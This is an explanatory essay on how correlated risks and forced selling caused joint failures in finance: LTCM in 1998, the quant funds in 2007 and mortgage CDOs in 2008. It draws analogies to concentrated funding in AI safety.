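# Correlations that spike in crises: what financial contagion teaches altruistic movements and AI safety

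## Diversification, correlation and joint failure

Diversification means spreading money or effort over several uncertain ventures, such as shares or charitable projects, so that one failure does not mean losing everything. How much it protects depends on whether the ventures fail for separate reasons. Suppose a donor funds ten projects, each with a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they all depend on the same event, such as whether a parliament passes a particular bill, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten fail is 80%. The average number of successes is two in either case. Ten projects can therefore amount to anything from one to ten independent chances of success, so counting them does not show how well the donor is protected.

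The same question applies to AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks of AI. Its bets include technical research on AI models, campaigns for laws and standards, training programmes, and individual careers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, has funded and staffed much of this work, and a few donors pay for a large part of it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are partly best guesses, describes the grantmaker Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. An earlier edition traces another source of grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, to a 2017 project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some organisations have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival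 and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters. But two of these now share a donor, because Moskovitz became a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

### The arithmetic of spreading bets

Statisticians measure the uncertainty of a bet by its variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and its expected value. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the bet. A coin toss that wins or loses $10 has an expected value of zero, a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of $10.

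The covariance of two bets is the average product of their deviations from their averages. It is positive if the bets tend to do well or badly together, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the two outcomes follow a straight-line relation. A correlation of zero means they have no such relation.

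Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, made these quantities the basis of a theory of investment. His formula for the variance of a whole portfolio adds up the variance of each holding and the covariance of every pair, all weighted by the money in them. A simple case follows from it. Let there be N bets with equal shares of the money, each with standard deviation s, and let every pair have the same correlation r. The N bets each contribute s²/N² to the variance. Each bet also pairs with N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1) terms of rs²/N². The square root of the total is

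standard deviation of the whole = s × √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N)

The fraction under the root equals (1 − r)/N + r. Adding bets shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so for any positive correlation the standard deviation falls towards s√r and never below it.

The table gives the standard deviation of the whole as a fraction of the standard deviation of a single bet, for a few illustrative correlations.

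| Number of bets | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten bets to a hundred barely reduces the spread. N bets with correlation r have the same spread as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) fully independent bets. Ten bets with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent bets, and adding more bets of the same kind can't raise that number above about 3.3.

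Markowitz rejected earlier writers' assumption that, with enough holdings, the law of large numbers would make a portfolio's return almost certain. Returns on shares, he argued, are "too intercorrelated" for that. For example, a portfolio of sixty railway companies is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he named this limit the "law of the average covariance". When holdings tend to move together, returns stay widely dispersed however many holdings there are.

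The formula also applies to projects that either succeed or fail, if success counts as one and failure as zero, but r is harder to estimate. An analyst can estimate the correlation between shares from their daily prices, whereas a policy campaign or a research programme may produce one result in ten years. Even for shares, Markowitz wanted judgement used to correct the statistical estimates, and for projects the estimate has to rest mostly on judgement.

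### What a single correlation can hide

A correlation also averages over good and bad conditions, so very different situations can have the same correlation. In an invented example, two investments of $100 each gain or lose $10 in an ordinary year, depending on separate coin tosses. In one year out of a hundred, a crisis makes both lose $50. Their correlation is zero in ordinary years and 0.2 over all years, which looks modest even though their $50 losses always happen together.

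Simple risk models typically assume that returns follow a joint bell curve. Under that assumption, if two investments have the same correlation of 0.2 and one has its worst year in a hundred, the other has its own worst year in a hundred only about 3% of the time, compared with 100% in the invented example. The difference lies entirely in these rare years, and there is about an 80% chance that an investor's twenty years of records include none of them.

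Correlation can miss tail dependence, the tendency of two outcomes to be extreme at the same time. The usual mathematical definition starts with the chance that one outcome is among its worst 1% given that the other is among its worst 1%, and takes the limit of that chance as the 1% shrinks towards zero. For a joint bell curve, the limit is zero for any correlation below 1. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010), a standard text on the subject, therefore treats linear correlation as the natural measure for bell-curve risks and their close relatives, and argues that risk managers need to look beyond it.

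The mistake gets worse as the portfolio grows. The average result of ten of the invented investments has a standard deviation of about $5.90, so the crisis loss of $50 is more than eight standard deviations from the mean. If results followed a bell curve, a loss that large could take a million billion years to occur, but in the example it happens once a century. Something similar seems to have happened to real risk models in 2007, when David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, reported "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Caccioli (2025) quotes the remark in *Understanding Financial Contagion* as anecdotal evidence that the usual tools work in normal markets and fail in others.

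### Borrowed money and forced sales

The crisis in the invented example has no stated cause. In real markets, a moderate fall in prices can turn into a crisis, largely because of borrowing.

Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses on the investor's own capital. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide for small investors from the US securities regulator, gives the example of an investor who buys a $50 share with $25 of their own money and $25 borrowed from a broker. If the share rises to $75, the investor makes 100% on their own money, compared with 50% without the loan. If it falls to $15, the investor loses the whole $25 and still owes the broker $10, plus interest.

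Lenders protect themselves with margin calls, demands for more cash or collateral after prices move against the borrower. In another of the SEC's examples, an investor buys $16,000 of securities, half of it with borrowed money. The securities fall to $12,000, which cuts the investor's own stake from $8,000 to $4,000. If the broker requires a stake of 40%, or $4,800, it can call for the missing $800. Under most agreements, the broker can also sell the securities without asking the investor.

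Extending the SEC's example shows how forced sales can cause more forced sales. An investor with no spare cash must sell $2,000 of securities to meet that $800 shortfall, because the investor's $4,000 stake has to be 40% of the value of the securities still held. If these sales and those of other borrowers in the same position push the price down by another 5%, the stake falls to $3,500, below the required $3,800, and the investor has to sell again.

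This is a fire sale, meaning forced selling that pushes prices down and so harms others who hold the same assets. Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define it as a forced sale at a "dislocated" price. The price can fall well below what the asset would fetch in calmer times because the buyers who know it best are often short of money for the same reason as the seller. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, add that outsiders may take a large sale as a sign that something is wrong with the asset and decide not to buy it.

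### Three routes to joint failure

Joint failure, in which several bets fail in the same event or period, can result from a shared cause, contagion, or similar reactions by parties in similar positions. This division follows *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoît, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 papers on financial crises. The survey splits each institution's investments into a part that depends on a factor common to all institutions and a part specific to that institution, then examines what else could make them all lose at once.

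Parties that have no dealings with each other can still suffer losses together if a common factor they all depend on falls far enough, as holders of many different American mortgages did in 2008. By analogy, AI safety projects could fail together if they share a donor or a technical assumption. Shared exposure may be accidental, but Benoît and colleagues also review reasons why banks would choose it. One is that a government can let a single bank fail but may feel obliged to rescue twenty, so banks that take the same risks enjoy a "too-many-to-fail" guarantee.

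Contagion is the spread of a failure to parties that the original shock did not hit directly. Under Benoît and colleagues' test, it is present when the results of two institutions are positively correlated even though the common factor has not moved. Jackson and Pernoud show the mechanism with two banks. The borrower has outside investments of 1.5 and owes 1 to the lender, which has outside investments of 0.5 and is therefore worth 1.5. If the borrower's investments fall to 0.5, it can repay only half its debt, and the lender's value drops to 1 though its own investments have not changed. If bankruptcy costs use up the borrower's remaining 0.5, the lender gets nothing back and is left with 0.5. A chain of such losses ran through crypto lenders in 2022. Contagion can also spread between firms that have no contract with each other, through what Jackson and Pernoud call "guilt by similarity",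 where the failure of one firm makes people doubt others that resemble it.

Diversification can either spread contagion or contain it. Caccioli illustrates this with a model by Gai and Kapadia, in which each bank divides a fixed amount of lending equally among its borrowers and one bank, picked at random, defaults. When each bank lends to very few others, the damage stays local. As banks spread their lending more widely, the loans begin to connect banks that a single default can ruin, and a cascade through the whole system becomes possible. When lending is spread wider still, each loan is so small that one default ruins hardly any other banks, and cascades become rare again. Just before that point, the system can look safe because cascades seldom start, but those that do reach almost every bank. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because researchers who put data from real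 banking systems into models of this type have typically found little contagion from loan defaults alone.

When parties react to a small shock in similar ways, they can turn it into a large one even if they owe each other nothing. The main financial example is the fire sale. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was caught in one in 1998, when trades that had seemed unrelated lost money together. Benoît and colleagues call this process amplification, and its distinguishing feature is that the same shock does more damage when the parties exposed to it have larger combined holdings. Caccioli classes the same process as "indirect contagion". Charities don't face margin calls, so the closest analogy would be a group of organisations that all lose income in the same month and turn to the same remaining donors, each making it harder for the others to find funding.

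The routes can also combine. Jackson and Pernoud describe two banks that hold similar assets and have lent to each other. A fall in the value of those assets weakens both banks, a forced sale by one weakens the other further, and the seller's default on its loan then causes the other to fail, although it might have survived any one of these losses. They cite evidence that this arrangement is common, since banks are much more likely to do business with each other when their portfolios are more alike.

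## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998: imitation and forced selling

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a type of private investment fund that faces few rules on borrowing. It began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader from the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included the Nobel laureates Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. Investors earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. In August and September 1998, the fund lost most of its capital on trades that its managers had thought were largely unrelated. In *Arbitrage*, a book chapter based partly on interviews with LTCM's partners and their competitors, MacKenzie (2006) argues that the trades lost money together because so many other firms had come to hold them too.

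### Trades that looked unrelated

LTCM specialised in arbitrage, which means trying to profit from a gap between the prices of similar assets. One of its trades used the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that together made up one oil group and split its income 60:40. Their share prices should therefore have kept a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch traded about 8% above it. LTCM bought Shell and sold short an equal value of Royal Dutch, which meant selling borrowed shares that it would later have to buy back. If oil prices or the whole stock market fell, it would lose on Shell and gain about as much on Royal Dutch. It would profit if the premium shrank, and it expected a change in British tax law to cause that.

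The gains from such a trade are small. For example, with $100 on each side and Shell's price unchanged, the fund would make about $7.40 if the premium disappeared and lose about $8.30 if it widened to 17%. LTCM therefore used a lot of leverage. It put up only $100–125 million of its own capital for one $5 billion position, and between 1994 and 1997 the fund's total assets were 14 to 31 times its capital.

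Other trades had no obvious connection with oil companies. LTCM bet on the shape of Japanese interest rates, on Italian government bonds, on whether particular mergers would go ahead, and on the gap between American mortgage bonds and government bonds. Many of its trades involved interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate. LTCM bet that the swap spread, the difference between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield of a similar government bond, would narrow in some countries and widen in others.

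These trades seemed separate because, according to MacKenzie, the correlations between them over five years of data were typically 0.1 or lower. Meriwether told him that the fund used about 0.3 in its risk analyses, as a safety margin. During the crisis the correlations jumped to around 0.7. To illustrate the effect, the table applies the formula for equal bets to ten positions at each of these levels, although LTCM's real positions differed in size and risk.

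| Correlation | Origin of the figure | Risk of ten positions, relative to one | Equivalent number of independent positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Upper end of LTCM's usual observations | 0.44 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | LTCM's safety assumption | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | Interview about the crisis | 0.85 | 1.4 |

The 0.7 figure comes from an interview that Richard Leahy, one of the fund's principals, gave after the event. MacKenzie interviewed LTCM's partners and staff in 1999 and 2000 and let them review and amend their quotations, as he explains in an earlier draft of the study, *Risk, Financial Crises, and Globalization* (2002). Some of the jump may also be a statistical by-product of larger price swings.

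Even if the figure is right, higher correlation explains only part of the damage. LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August 1998. In its risk model, the standard deviation of the fund's value was 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month, so the August loss was more than ten standard deviations. If the correlation in the ten-position example rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the monthly standard deviation grows to about 5.9%, and the loss is still more than seven standard deviations. The individual trades must also have moved much further than LTCM had assumed. For instance, it had assumed a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points a year for the American swap spread, which rose by 0.23 points in about two months.

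None of this had looked reckless beforehand. The fund's value had varied by 11% a year, less than the model implied and much less than the 20% investors had been told to expect. LTCM had also calculated what would happen in a stock-market crash or a default by the Italian government, and had bought what amounted to insurance against the default.

### From imitation to a run

LTCM tried to keep its trades secret, but its profits were well known, and Meriwether recalled that traders elsewhere were asked why they couldn't match them. In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Some traders also imitated the models. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, said that less expert traders watched what Meriwether's group at Salomon bought, inferred what its model must be showing, and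 adjusted their own models until the results were similar.

Some evidence of imitation comes from outside MacKenzie's interviews. American Banker's *Some Banks Said to Have Imitated Hedge Funds' Risky Trading Patterns*, a press report from October 1998, cited analysts who said that banks carrying out trades for managers like Meriwether often copied those trades with their own money. Schinasi (1999), in *Systemic Aspects of Recent Turbulence in Mature Markets*, noted that European and Japanese institutions had taken similar leveraged risks, some of them on a very large scale. But firms can end up with the same positions without copying anyone. Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage trading at Salomon in 1998, told MacKenzie that many traders had learned the same approach and would have spotted the same opportunities anyway. He called the results "consensus trades". MacKenzie calls the whole set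 of overlapping holdings a "superportfolio".

The imitators probably helped LTCM at first, because their purchases closed price gaps sooner, but they also made new opportunities harder to find. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, more than a third of its capital, and apparently kept its positions as large as before. Its leverage rose as a result, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

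The selling began at Salomon, where LTCM's partners had once worked. Salomon got a new owner in 1997, and its American arbitrage desk had lost about $200 million by June 1998. On 7 July Salomon announced that it would close the desk. Management had another desk sell its holdings. According to Kaplanis, that desk sold faster than it otherwise would have because it did not have to answer for the losses. Prices moved against every firm with similar positions.

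On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but other firms lost heavily there and sold unrelated holdings to meet their lenders' demands. Investors began to prefer safe assets that were easy to sell, a shift known as a flight to quality. LTCM typically owned the riskier or harder-to-sell asset in a pair and had sold the other short, so it lost on many trades at once. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone.

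LTCM's partners had known that price gaps could widen before they closed. They had assumed that other traders would then step in to buy the cheap asset, which would limit the damage. Most did the opposite, for reasons that had little to do with whether they still believed in the trades:

- Senior managers lost patience. A large British bank with no tradition of such trading closed its bet on British swap spreads because the managers disliked the daily swings.
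- Hedge funds feared withdrawals. Kaplanis said that clients started to take their money out after losses of 15% or so, and funds sold in order to avoid showing larger ones.
- Many trading desks had to cut their positions when they reached a preset risk limit, and losses and wilder prices brought them closer to it.

LTCM was better protected than most against withdrawals, since its investors had agreed to leave their money in for at least three years. At the end of August it still had about $4 billion of working capital, including a credit line, and was using only $2.1 billion of it to finance positions. Many of its trades had also become more attractive. The Royal Dutch premium had at times passed 17%, and anyone who could hold the trade until the premium vanished in 2001 would recover the losses and make a profit.

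Once LTCM announced its August loss, it no longer had time to wait for price gaps to narrow. On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the loss, described the wide price gaps as an unusually good opportunity and invited them to put in more money. Merton recalled that the letter was on the internet five minutes later. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which let insurers pass on the risk of storm damage, fell by 20%. The risk of hurricanes had not changed, but other traders knew or believed that LTCM owned some of the bonds and expected it to have to sell.

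The letter also changed how LTCM's trading partners behaved. Most of its contracts required the losing side to hand over collateral each day to cover the loss at current market prices. By September many of the assets hardly traded, so banks could defend a wide range of prices. A bank that expected LTCM to fail did best by choosing the price worst for the fund, because it would then hold more collateral when the failure came. The Working Group confirms that some partners tried to value positions at what they would fetch in a liquidation. LTCM could dispute a price by asking three outside dealers for quotes, but those dealers also expected it to fail. Unfavourable pricing cost LTCM about $1 billion on the stock-index options it had sold, nearly half of its September losses. Each bank was protecting itself sensibly, but together they made LTCM's failure more likely.

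By 21 September the fund was days from default. It estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it failed. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main firms together, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The original owners kept a stake worth about $400 million. According to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the congressional audit office, the Federal Reserve worried that if LTCM and other firms with related positions all sold at once, some markets might stop working for a time. The new owners sold the portfolio gradually and finished in December 1999.

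### Leverage, flight to quality or overlapping positions?

The Working Group considered excessive leverage the main policy issue. LTCM's assets were 28 times its capital at the end of 1997, so a net loss of less than 4% of its assets would have wiped out the capital. But large investment banks had similar ratios. GAO's figures for 1998 are 34 for Goldman Sachs, 30 for Merrill Lynch, 28 for Lehman Brothers and 22 for Morgan Stanley. The comparison is imperfect, because the banks held less volatile assets and had other sources of income. MacKenzie accepts that a fund with little debt would have come under far less strain, but he objects that leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable to large price movements, but not why they happened.

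The Working Group attributed the market movements to the flight to quality. LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets, but it was "not very well diversified as to strategy" because most of its trades were bets that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. On this view, the trades had shared an exposure from the start, but it did not show up in five years of data from a calm period.

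The two explanations call for different precautions. If LTCM's trades fell together because they all depended on investors' appetite for risk, someone who studied the trades closely enough could have found that out. If they fell together because the same firms owned them, the analyst would also have had to find out who else held them and what might make those holders sell. By analogy, the same would apply to projects backed by grantmakers who follow one another's choices.

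A general flight to quality and sales by LTCM and its imitators would have caused the same losses on most of LTCM's trades, so MacKenzie looked for cases where their effects would differ. He compared markets where LTCM had positions with similar markets where it had none. A flight to quality should have affected them all about equally, while sales by LTCM and its imitators should have had the most effect where those firms had positions. He also looked at the few trades in which LTCM owned the safer asset of the pair. A flight to quality should have made the fund money on these trades, while sales by firms with the same trade should have lost it money.

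Swap spreads allow both comparisons. LTCM had bet that the spread would narrow in the United States and Britain, so firms getting out of the same bet would widen it. In France, LTCM had bet on a wider spread, so their exits would narrow it. In Japan, its positions roughly cancelled out. The figures are averages in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
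|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The options trades show a similar pattern. LTCM had sold five-year options on share indices in the United States, Britain, France, Switzerland and Germany, and would lose if traders began to expect larger swings in those indices. The yearly swings implied by option prices rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points in these five markets. In Japan, where LTCM had not sold such options, they rose by 4.7 points. The extra yield on top-rated commercial mortgage bonds, which LTCM owned, rose by 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for company bonds with a greater risk of default.

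MacKenzie had usable price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine moved as he would expect if investors with overlapping holdings were selling. A flight to quality alone can't explain five of the moves, and possibly can't explain the other four. He argues that the sales happened in addition to a flight to quality. The *69th Annual Report* of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, also describes both processes.

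The test is good evidence that ownership affected prices, but weaker evidence that imitation did. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's own portfolio as a stand-in. He points out that traders selling whatever they thought LTCM owned would have had the same effect on September's prices. LTCM was also big enough to move some markets by itself, with more than 10% of outstanding contracts in a few futures markets. The test covered only nine positions, several of them closely related, and its prices came from JWM Partners, the firm Meriwether's group set up after LTCM.

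MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks in the United States set off another flight to quality. JWM Partners held trades broadly similar to LTCM's on a smaller scale, and returned about zero that month. No large hedge fund failed. His interviewees thought that the total money in such trades might have been only a tenth of the 1998 level, which fits the idea that crowding made the outcome worse in 1998. But JWM was also using less leverage than LTCM had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of crowding from that of leverage.

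### Crowded positions again in August 2007

A similar episode hit "quant" funds, which pick shares with statistical models, in the American stock market in August 2007, during the week that led Goldman's finance chief to speak of 25-standard-deviation moves. Many of these funds bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short, so that a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect them. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. The main markets were calm on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

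The funds did not disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. With N shares, the weight on share i is

weight = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

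The weights add up to zero, so purchases and short sales balance. The strategy makes money when the previous day's price movements partly reverse and loses money when they continue. Its losses can therefore help detect large liquidations, which push the same prices in the same direction for days.

The strategy, applied to several thousand American shares, lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 had been 0.52%. These figures are for a fund with $100 of capital for every $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales. Khandani and Lo thought $25 of capital was more realistic, because more money invested in the same opportunities had cut the strategy's average daily return from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and funds would have needed about four times the leverage to earn what they used to. With that leverage, the simulated fund lost just over a quarter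 of its capital in three days.

On Friday 10 August it gained 23.67%. Its daily returns for the whole week added up to a loss of only 1.72%, so most of the harm fell on funds that had cut their positions before that day. The quick recovery suggests that a rushed sale caused the losses, because prices pushed down by such a sale tend to recover once it is over, whereas bad news about the companies would have changed prices more permanently. Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund or bank sold a portfolio of this type in a hurry, perhaps to meet margin calls on its mortgage-related investments. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money, reduced their own positions and made the losses worse.

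They add a thought experiment to show how little the shares in a trade need to have in common for funds to lose money together. Every American share has an identification number. Suppose several large funds buy all the shares with odd numbers and sell short all those with even numbers. Nothing about the companies links the shares in either group. But if one fund has to liquidate, its trades push the odd-numbered shares down and the even-numbered ones up, and all the other funds lose money.

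The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August and September 1998, while LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then combined bond arbitrage with this kind of share trading, that less money was invested in it, and that the funds used less leverage. If so, the strategy became exposed to the next crisis because of changes in who else was using it and how much they had borrowed.

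Khandani and Lo call their account of 2007 tentative because it rests on a simulation that ignores trading costs and on indirect evidence about the funds. Their later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), uses more detailed data and supports the idea of forced selling, but over a longer period, with signs of trouble from July until the end of the year. They also traced two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and the other lasting from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They concluded that from 8 August, traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell suddenly withdrew their money, which left fewer buyers for the funds that still had to sell.

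## The 2008 crisis: one cause behind many mortgages

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American mortgages, especially subprime ones, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Banks had combined thousands of these loans at a time and sold claims on the repayments to investors around the world. Many of the claims were rated AAA, the top credit rating, on the reasoning that borrowers in different places would not all stop paying at once. But nearly all the mortgages depended on American house prices, which began to fall across the country after 2006. This link was more direct than the one between LTCM's trades, which had lost money together partly because the same firms held them.

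### Turning risky loans into safe claims

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how a bank could make safe securities out of risky loans. The bank pools the loans in a separate legal entity and divides the claims on the pool into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first losses. The middle tranche loses money only after the junior tranche is wiped out, and the senior tranche loses money only after both of the others are. Junior investors get a higher return for taking more of the risk.

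Their simplest example has two loans, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The junior claim pays $1 only if both borrowers repay. The senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If p is the chance that one loan defaults and r is the correlation between the two defaults, then

chance that both default = p² + r × p(1 − p)

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
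|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the loans are independent, the senior claim is a tenth as risky as either loan. At a correlation of 0.3, its risk is nearly four times what it is when the loans are independent, and at a correlation of 1, the slicing gives no protection. The average loss on the two loans is the same in every row, because correlation only moves risk between the junior and senior claims. An analyst could therefore estimate the default rate correctly and still badly misjudge the senior claim's risk.

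Pooling more loans makes a larger share of the slices safe. If three independent loans, each with a 10% chance of default, are pooled and cut into three slices, the slices fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two of the three are safer than any single loan. With hundreds of loans, most of the money could go into AAA slices. In 2007, about 60% of the world's structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bond issues.

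The middle slices were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, describes how banks solved this by packaging them into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A typical CDO combined slices from many mortgage pools, mostly rated A or BBB, and divided the new pool into slices again. Most of the new slices got AAA ratings, because the rating agencies believed that if one BBB slice went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time. According to figures from the rating agency Moody's, cited by Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs by value that held other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

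### The Gaussian copula

To rate these slices, the agencies had to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together. Their software used versions of the Gaussian copula, a way of joining the default risks of single loans into one joint probability. It gives each loan a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold. For a loan with a 10% chance of default, the threshold is the value that cuts off the lowest 10% of the curve. In the one-factor version, the scores are related because they all contain the same term:

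score of loan i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a factor common to all the loans, such as the state of the housing market, and Zᵢ is the luck of one borrower. M and Zᵢ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans, which is not the same as the correlation between their defaults. If each loan has a 10% chance of default and ρ = 0.3, two loans will both default about 2.2% of the time, which is a default correlation of only 0.13.

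In a very large pool, the luck of individual borrowers averages out, so M alone determines how many default. The next table applies the formula to such a pool, using illustrative figures and a long-run default rate of 10% in every column.

| Common factor | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions (M = 1) | 10% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Average conditions (M = 0) | 10% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
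| Worst 1 in 100 (M = −2.33) | 10% | 28% | 50% |

In good conditions, the pool with the highest correlation has the fewest defaults. Someone with data only from good years could easily conclude that its loans are the safest of the three, although half of them would default in a severe slump.

Large-scale subprime lending was new, and house prices had risen for most of the period covered by the rating agencies' data. Gary Witt, a former manager in Moody's CDO unit, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had no good model for the correlations between mortgage securities, so they "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. Moody's then revised its method in June 2005, according to a list of its papers in Witt's written testimony (Witt 2010). The new estimates drew on years of rising house prices and few missed payments. Moody's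 raised the correlation for two securities with mortgages from the same region, but it still rated mortgage securities as less closely correlated than securities backed by car loans or credit-card debt. After the crash, it adopted a correlation two to three times as high.

Fitch, another agency, relied on rising house prices even more directly. Coval and colleagues quote an account of a March 2007 call in which Fitch's staff told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. If prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, they said, the model would "break down completely", and the damage might reach AA or AAA slices.

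### What happened to the AAA slices

Such errors do much more harm to a repackaged slice than to an original one. Coval and colleagues simulated forty pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a bond that defaulted still paid half its value. In each pool, the junior slice absorbed losses up to 6%, the middle slice those from 6% to 12%, and the senior slice the rest. They then pooled the forty middle slices and divided that pool the same way. With a default correlation of 0.2 within each pool and none between pools, 88% of each original pool and 94% of the repackaged pool earned an AAA rating.

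Doubling the bonds' chance of default from 5% to 10% cut the expected payoff of the original senior slice by only 0.01%, although its rating fell. The same change halved the expected payoff of the repackaged middle slice, which had also been rated AAA. With the default rate back at 5%, raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the repackaged slice's expected payoff by 25%.

Even these results assume that the forty pools are independent. Each original middle slice had about a 2% chance of losing money. If a single cause, such as a national fall in house prices, made all forty lose money at once, even the top repackaged slice could have close to a 2% chance of loss. That is about twenty times the five-year default rate of AAA company bonds.

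Actual losses followed a similar pattern. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) examined mortgage securities issued without a guarantee from a government-backed agency. Those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. The subprime securities among them lost an average of only 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in a statistics blog post, *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). One likely reason is that subprime pools had thicker junior slices to absorb losses. Losses across all securities issued without an agency guarantee, whatever their rating, were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis market value, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

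CDOs did far worse. *Collateral damage*, a study of CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities, counts 727 publicly traded issues with a total face value of $641 billion. Researchers expected about $420 billion of that, roughly two-thirds, to be lost. Rating agencies cut 27 of the 30 AAA slices in Merrill Lynch's 2007 CDOs to "junk", their term for bonds with a high risk of default. By August 2008, an index of twenty BBB mortgage slices from early 2007, the kind CDOs bought, had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5.

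Similarly, a donor to AI safety might support several grantmaking funds, each of which supports dozens of projects. The donations are then spread in two layers, across projects within each fund and across the funds themselves. The second layer adds much less protection if all the funds depend on the same technical assumption or on the reputation of the same movement.

### How the losses reached assets unrelated to housing

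Mortgage losses were small compared with the crisis that followed. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen put subprime losses at several hundred billion dollars, or about 5% of the stock market's value. By late 2008, shares had lost more than $8 trillion. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that the mortgage losses did so much damage because they fell mainly on highly leveraged institutions, which had borrowed short-term to buy long-term assets.

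Their model connects two kinds of liquidity. Market liquidity is how easily people can trade an asset at close to its underlying value. Funding liquidity is how easily traders can borrow. Traders keep markets liquid by buying when others are in a hurry to sell, but they need money to do so. To buy an asset for $100, a trader might borrow $90 and put up the other $10, which is called the margin.

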